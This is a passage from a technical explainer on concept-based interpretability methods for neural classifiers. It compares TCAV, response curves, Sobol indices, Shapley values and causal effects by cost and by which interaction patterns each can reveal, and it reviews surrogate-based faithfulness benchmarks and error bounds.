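In the last three columns of the table, "yes" means that the result shows the reversal (for the peak) or the dependence on a second concept (for the switch and the gate). "Partly" means that the concept gets a non-neutral score but the result doesn't show the pattern. The ratings assume an early layer, inputs from inside and outside the class, and a list that includes both concepts.

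| Method | Question | Shows direction of effect? | Needs | Peak | Switch | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV score | For what share of the class would slightly more of the concept raise the logit? | Yes | Concept examples, gradients | No | No | Partly |
| Individual sensitivities, split by concept | How steep is the logit at each input? | Yes | Same as TCAV | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Concept Gradient, per input | How much does the logit change per unit of the concept? | Yes | More concept examples, gradients | Yes | Yes | Partly |
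| RCAV score | For what share of the class does a fixed step raise the probability? | Yes | Concept examples, runs of the later layers | No | No | Partly |
| Response curves, per input | How does the output change over a range of steps? | Yes | Same as RCAV | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated sensitivity (ICS) | How much credit does the concept get for the output, compared with a baseline? | No, only credit | Concept examples, gradients, a baseline | Partly | Partly | Partly |
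| TCAR | What share of the class has the concept? | No | Concept examples, activations | No | No | No |
| Shapley values of the logit | What is the concept's share of the logit? | No, only credit | A definition of "absent", runs for many subsets | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| ConceptSHAP | What is the concept's share of the recoverable accuracy? | No | Labelled inputs, a trained decoder | Partly | Partly | Partly |
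| Double difference | Does the joint effect differ from the sum of the separate effects? | Only of the interaction | Two CAVs, runs of the later layers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Second derivatives along CAVs | How does the slope change along a concept? | Only of the change in slope | Two CAVs, gradients | Partly | Yes | No |
| First-order and total Sobol indices | What share of the output's variance involves the concept? | No | Concept amounts the analyst can vary | Partly | Yes | Yes |
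| Conditional and local tests | Does the output depend on the concept, given the others? | No | Concept amounts and outputs for many inputs | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Average causal effect (CaCE) | What does changing the concept in the input do on average? | Yes | Changed inputs, outputs | Yes, with three levels | No | Partly |
| Individual causal effects | What does changing the concept do to each input? | Yes | Changed inputs, outputs | Yes, with three levels | Yes | Yes |

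Only response curves and individual causal effects reveal all three patterns, and neither gives a single number per class. An analyst who can query a model but can't see its activations can use only the methods in the last two rows, or a conditional test with concept amounts from another source, such as human labels.

### The cost of 10 concepts and 1,000 inputs

TCAV takes little compute because the gradient of the zebra logit doesn't depend on the concept. The analyst can compute 1,000 gradients once and reuse them for any number of CAVs. Ten concepts with 30 CAVs each need 300,000 dot products, which take very little time. One backward pass also produces the gradients at every layer it passes through, so adding layers mainly requires more memory and more CAVs.

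Taking a finite step requires rerunning the later layers for every direction and step size. The table leaves out the ordinary run on each unchanged input, except in the Shapley value row, where that run is one of the 1,024 coalitions (subsets of the 10 concepts).

| Method | Per input | For 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV, any number of CAVs | 1 gradient | 1,000 gradients |
| ICS with 50 points and a shared baseline | 50 gradients | 50,000 gradients |
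| One finite step | 10 runs | 10,000 runs |
| Response curves with nine step sizes | 90 runs | 90,000 runs |
| Second derivatives for all pairs | 20 gradients | 20,000 gradients |
| Double differences for all 45 pairs | 55 runs | 55,000 runs |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 runs | 1,024,000 runs |
| Sobol indices for each input, 32 samples | 384 runs | 384,000 runs |
| Individual causal effects, one change per concept | 10 edits and 10 full runs | 10,000 edits and 10,000 full runs |

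The 45 pairs need only 55 runs per input because they share the 10 runs that change a single concept. Every interaction index can be computed from the runs for exact Shapley values, since the indices use the same coalitions. Significance tests can take more computation than the scores. RCAV's permutation test with 500 shuffled CAVs for each of the 10 concepts would take 5 million runs if it never stopped early, while the same test on TCAV scores would reuse the 1,000 gradients.

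Computing Sobol indices takes N(m + 2) runs for N samples and m concepts, according to *The Uranie platform* (2018), which describes open-source software for uncertainty analysis. Two sets of N runs use independent random combinations of concept amounts. Each of the other m sets takes one concept's amounts from one of these two sets and the remaining amounts from the other. With 1,000 samples and 10 concepts, computing one pair of indices per concept takes 12,000 runs. Computing the indices separately for each input, as CRAFT does, takes 32 × 12 = 384 runs per input with 32 samples and the same 10 concepts. The Jansen estimator, which CRAFT uses for images and *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) uses for text, can provide the total indices alone with N(m + 1) runs.

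Measuring only single concepts and pairs takes fewer runs. *Sensitivity analysis from a single input/output sample* (2023) reports that designs can estimate all first-order and second-order indices with 2N runs, or 2,000 here, by reusing their runs. This would be enough for the switch, because all of its variance comes from one pair. It would miss a three-way interaction such as h = abc, and the number of runs needed for total indices still grows with the number of concepts.

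Analysts can also save runs by accepting noisier estimates. *Look at the Variance!* (2021) computes Sobol indices for image regions with 3,936 runs per image by default. With 492 runs, the method's score on a deletion test worsened from 0.121 to 0.151 (lower is better), which the paper describes as still competitive.

Running a method often takes less effort than collecting its data and choosing its settings. TCAV needs a few dozen example pictures per concept, whereas the kernel classifiers behind TCAR used 400 labelled examples. At CEBaB's rate of 25 cents per edit, 10,000 edited texts would cost 2,500 dollars, not including checking. The alternatives also have more settings than TCAV, such as the step size, baseline, masks, list of concepts, or the kernel and sampler of a conditional test, and each can change the result.

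The results are also harder to explain. Most people understand the sentence "More stripes would raise the zebra output for 75% of zebra photographs." Without help, few readers could use the Sobol result for the gate, which is that stripes alone account for a third of the output's variance, and two thirds including interactions, under an assumed distribution of animals.

### An order of work

The following order starts with what TCAV has already computed and leaves the expensive steps until there is a reason for them.

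1. Write down the question, including the class, the inputs, the output and the size of the change. "Would slightly more stripes raise the zebra logit for zebra photographs?" is a question for TCAV. "Would the network still recognise this zebra without stripes?" is not.
2. Check the concept classifier on new examples, and compare the CAV with those of related concepts. Then plot the individual sensitivities next to those of random CAVs. If the classifier is poor, collect better examples or try a kernel classifier before going on, because later steps along the same CAV will have the same problem.
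3. If the sensitivities hardly vary, check whether only linear steps follow the layer. If so, move to an earlier layer. Measure the probability as well as the logit if the decision depends on probabilities.
4. Plot a response curve for each input over the range that real inputs cover. Do this when the sensitivities have both signs, when they are all close to zero, or when the question is about a large change.
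5. If the curves differ between inputs, split them by other concepts and compute double differences for the pairs that seem responsible. Confirm the result on new inputs, especially after trying all 45 pairs.
6. If the decision depends on what causes the output, change the concept in the input and run the whole network again. A claim that a hiring model treats women differently needs this step, and so does a plan to alter the inputs.

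The last step also needs care when the analyst can only estimate the changed inputs. Toker and colleagues published the three most important concepts for three combinations of dataset and model. Their best method, matching with a fine-tuned encoder, identified all three concepts for the disease posts, but only two of the three for the nurse interviews and two of the three for the job applications. In the job applications, it listed age instead of race, an error that would matter greatly in an audit for discrimination.

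### When TCAV is enough

An analyst can stop after the second step and report the TCAV score if all of these are true:

- The question is about the direction of a small change, for inputs like the ones tested.
- The concept classifier works well on new examples, and the CAV is not close to that of another relevant concept.
- Nearly all the sensitivities have the same sign and are clearly larger than those of random CAVs.
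- Scores from several layers, including an early one, agree on the direction.

Layers disagree fairly often about the direction of a concept's effect. Nicolson and colleagues calculated the share of layers whose TCAV score was above the average for random CAVs, then converted it into a consistency score, |2 × share − 1|, which is 1 if all layers agree and 0 if they are evenly split. The consistency score averaged 0.87 across 16 concepts and six ImageNet classes, but 14% of the scores were 0.5 or lower, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. On their synthetic shapes, 23% of the scores were 0.5 or lower.

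In one example, classifiers for "striped" were over 96% accurate at every layer tested. Scores at a layer near the end of a ResNet-50 indicated that stripes favour "tiger" and "leopard", while scores at earlier layers indicated no sensitivity. The scores alone can't show whether the effects at earlier layers were tiny or cancelled each other out, but a histogram of the sensitivities could.

Concluding that a concept has no effect requires more evidence than concluding that it has a consistent effect. Sensitivities near zero are not enough, as the plain horse in the gate model shows. The analyst should also see flat response curves for individual inputs over the realistic range. A total Sobol index near zero is also good evidence of no effect, and *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) uses it to define a non-influential input. Either way, the conclusion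 applies only to the range and combinations that the analyst tried.

A TCAV score near 0.5 with large sensitivities of both signs is never a reason to stop the analysis. A score near 1 can be a reason to stop, but it doesn't rule out an interaction, as with the gate.

### Building a surrogate from the explanation

Repeating the analysis is the easiest check on a result. *ConceptSMILE* (2026), a framework for auditing concept explanations, measures consistency as the variance and standard deviation of importance scores over repeated runs. But a consistent score can still be misleading. The switch, for example, scores 0.5 in every run. The analyst therefore also has to compare the explanation with the network.

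In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), Kumar and Ahuja make this comparison with a surrogate, a simple model that predicts the network's output from the explanation alone. If the explanation is faithful, the surrogate's predictions should be close to the network's. They reject deletion tests because setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, may affect other concepts, and may produce activations unlike any real ones.

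Kumar and Ahuja also object to two earlier surrogates. ICE's surrogate (Invertible Concept-based Explanations, which factorises activations much like CRAFT) rebuilds the activation from the concept amounts and runs the network's last layer on it. ConceptSHAP's surrogate rebuilds the activation with a small trained network. Neither surrogate uses the importance scores, so the scores could be completely wrong without affecting the result. A person reading an explanation also could not rebuild an activation.

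Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), predicts the logit of class i with a weighted sum,

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ cᵢₖ + constant

where cᵢₖ is the amount of concept k in the input and αᵢₖ is its importance for the class. SURF has two error measures. The first is the average absolute error of the logits over all classes. The second is half the sum of the absolute errors of the class probabilities, which runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for completely different ones.

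To test the measures, Kumar and Ahuja made three explanations of a ResNet-50 that recognises 101 kinds of objects. The first consists of the weights of the network's last layer, so it is perfect by construction. The second keeps the same directions but has random importance scores, and the third is entirely random. The table gives the probability error of each surrogate.

| Explanation | SURF | ICE's surrogate | ConceptSHAP's surrogate |
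|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own weights | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importance scores | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Everything random | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

Only SURF's score gets worse at each step. This is good evidence that ICE's surrogate ignores importance, but SURF had an advantage because the perfect explanation has exactly the same form as SURF's weighted sum. The result for ConceptSHAP's surrogate probably comes from failed training, because with one concept per class, its small network could in principle have reproduced the logits almost exactly from the perfect explanation.

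The test also shows why accuracy is a poor measure of faithfulness. With random importance scores, SURF's surrogate still matched the network's top class for 97.5% of images, even though its probabilities were almost entirely wrong.

### Seven methods compared

Kumar and Ahuja then tested seven methods that discover their own concepts, with five concepts per class. These are the results for the same ResNet-50:

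| Method | Form of the concepts | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | Directions from a singular value decomposition | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | Directions from a factorisation without negative entries | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | Directions from a factorisation without negative entries | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | Directions trained for completeness | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
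| MCD | Subspaces with several dimensions | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | Subspaces found from image segments | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 505 features shared by all classes, five active at a time | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. The sparse autoencoder also had the lowest errors on two other image networks. In a test on age estimation, its surrogate differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average, which is large given that the network's own estimates were off by 5.14 years. Finding more concepts barely helped CDISCO, ICE, CRAFT and ConceptSHAP, or made them worse. Kumar and Ahuja explain that most methods learn a class's concepts only from images of that class, so they describe the logits of other classes badly.

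Another likely reason is that some importance scores were never meant to be weights in a sum. CRAFT's scores are Sobol indices, which have no sign and aren't in units of the logit. In the invented zebra photograph from earlier, "striped" and "spotted" together contribute −1 to the logit. A surrogate that multiplies their amounts, 2 and 1, by their Sobol indices predicts 2 × 0.31 + 1 × 0.69 = 1.31, even though both indices are correct. For MCD, by contrast, Kumar and Ahuja set the importance scores to the true slopes.

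The benchmark is therefore good evidence against reading these scores as weights, but weaker evidence that the scores are wrong for their intended purpose. It also covers only the final layer, so a low SURF error doesn't rule out a reversal or an interaction at an earlier layer.

### How far attributions can miss the output

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, derive limits on this kind of error. They treat a set of discovered concepts as an autoencoder. An encoder turns the activation into concept amounts, and a decoder turns the amounts back into an activation. An attribution then gives each concept a contribution to the logit, and the contributions plus a baseline should add up to the network's output. The error has two possible sources:

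attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error

All three errors are root mean squares over the inputs. The fidelity error measures the difference between the network's output on the original activation and its output on the rebuilt one. The additivity error measures the difference between the output on the rebuilt activation and the sum of the contributions.

The fidelity error is at most L times the error of the rebuilt activations, where L is an upper limit on how much the later layers can magnify a change. For a single logit at the last layer, L is the length of that logit's weight vector. If that length is 2 and the rebuilt activations are off by 0.3, the logit is off by at most 0.6.

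The additivity error is zero if the decoder and the later layers are both linear (apart from constants). Otherwise, it depends on how sharply the output curves:

additivity error ≤ M √(average of ‖c‖⁴)

Here c is the vector of concept amounts, and M is the limit on how fast the gradient can change. This bound holds for occlusion, gradient times input, and insertion, which adds one concept at a time to the baseline.

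Kůr and colleagues tested the bounds on a ResNet-50 with five kinds of autoencoder and up to 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its bound at the penultimate layer and about a tenth at the end of the last block, which is close enough for the bound to serve as a rough guarantee. For the one autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder, the bound on the attribution error was hundreds of times the actual error. That decoder also contained ReLUs, whose gradient jumps, so no finite M exists wherever an input crosses a jump. The researchers estimated M by sampling.

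These guarantees don't apply directly to TCAV or TCAR, because neither has a decoder. An analyst could add one, but the bound would probably be large with a short list of concepts.

### Why sums penalise some interactions and conceal others

The three small models show what the additivity error detects. Their concepts describe the layer perfectly, so the fidelity error is zero and any remaining error comes from adding up the contributions. With a baseline of zero and all the inputs used before, the errors are:

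| Attribution | Peak | Switch | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Occlusion | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 2.30 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Shapley values | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For "good", insertion gives both concepts 0, because neither produces the logit of 1 alone. Occlusion gives both 1, because removing either one removes the whole logit, so the contributions add up to 2. Both sums differ from the logit by 1, which is a useful warning that the concepts interact. Shapley values give each concept 0.5. Their sum is always correct, so it can't provide this warning. Contributions can also add up correctly when an effect reverses, as the zeros for the peak show.

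Shapley values can fit every input because their contributions are recalculated for each one. A surrogate like SURF's uses the same weights for all inputs, so any interaction it can't represent becomes error. The best additive surrogate for the switch predicts 0 for all four phrases and explains none of the variance. The best one for the gate explains two thirds of the variance and predicts 0.75 for the zebra, 0.25 for an animal with only one of the two concepts, and −0.25 for an animal with neither. An analyst might accept that fit without noticing that stripes alone have no effect.

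A linear surrogate also fails on the peak, where the best straight line is flat. An additive surrogate that allows a curve for each concept would fit the peak perfectly. Correlations have the same weakness as straight lines. *ConceptSMILE* measures faithfulness by correlating the strength of a change with the absolute size of the response. For the peak's logit, starting at a = 0, this correlation would be zero, because steps of 0, 1 and 2 would give responses of 0, 1 and 0.

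An explanation can also be right for some inputs and wrong for the rest. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) splits the overall error into the error on the inputs an explanation was made for and the error on all others, and notes that the second can be large even if the first is small. In the switch, the rule "the logit is a" is exactly right for phrases without "not". For phrases with "not", it is off by 2, so the average squared error over all four phrases is 2, twice that of always predicting 0. The analyst should therefore report the error separately for each group of inputs.

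A fairer surrogate includes terms for pairs of concepts, like the pairwise model that Ma and colleagues fitted. With 10 concepts, it has 56 coefficients. Additional coefficients always improve the fit on the inputs used to estimate them, so the analyst fits an additive and a pairwise surrogate to some of the inputs and compares their errors on the others. If the pairwise surrogate has much lower error, single importance scores don't adequately summarize the concepts' effects.

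The pairwise terms can come from n-Shapley values. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* explains that these include interactions of up to n concepts and become an exact description when n equals the number of concepts. That full description would have 1,024 terms here. The choice of method matters because some methods, including Integrated Hessians, mix part of the interaction into the terms for single concepts, as *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) points out.

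A language model can also serve as the surrogate. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues) tests whether one can predict a network's outputs when given the explanation. A language model could apply a rule such as "'good' counts against the review when it follows 'not'", which no additive surrogate can use. It could also guess many outputs from what it has already learned about reviews, so the analyst should compare its accuracy with and without the explanation.
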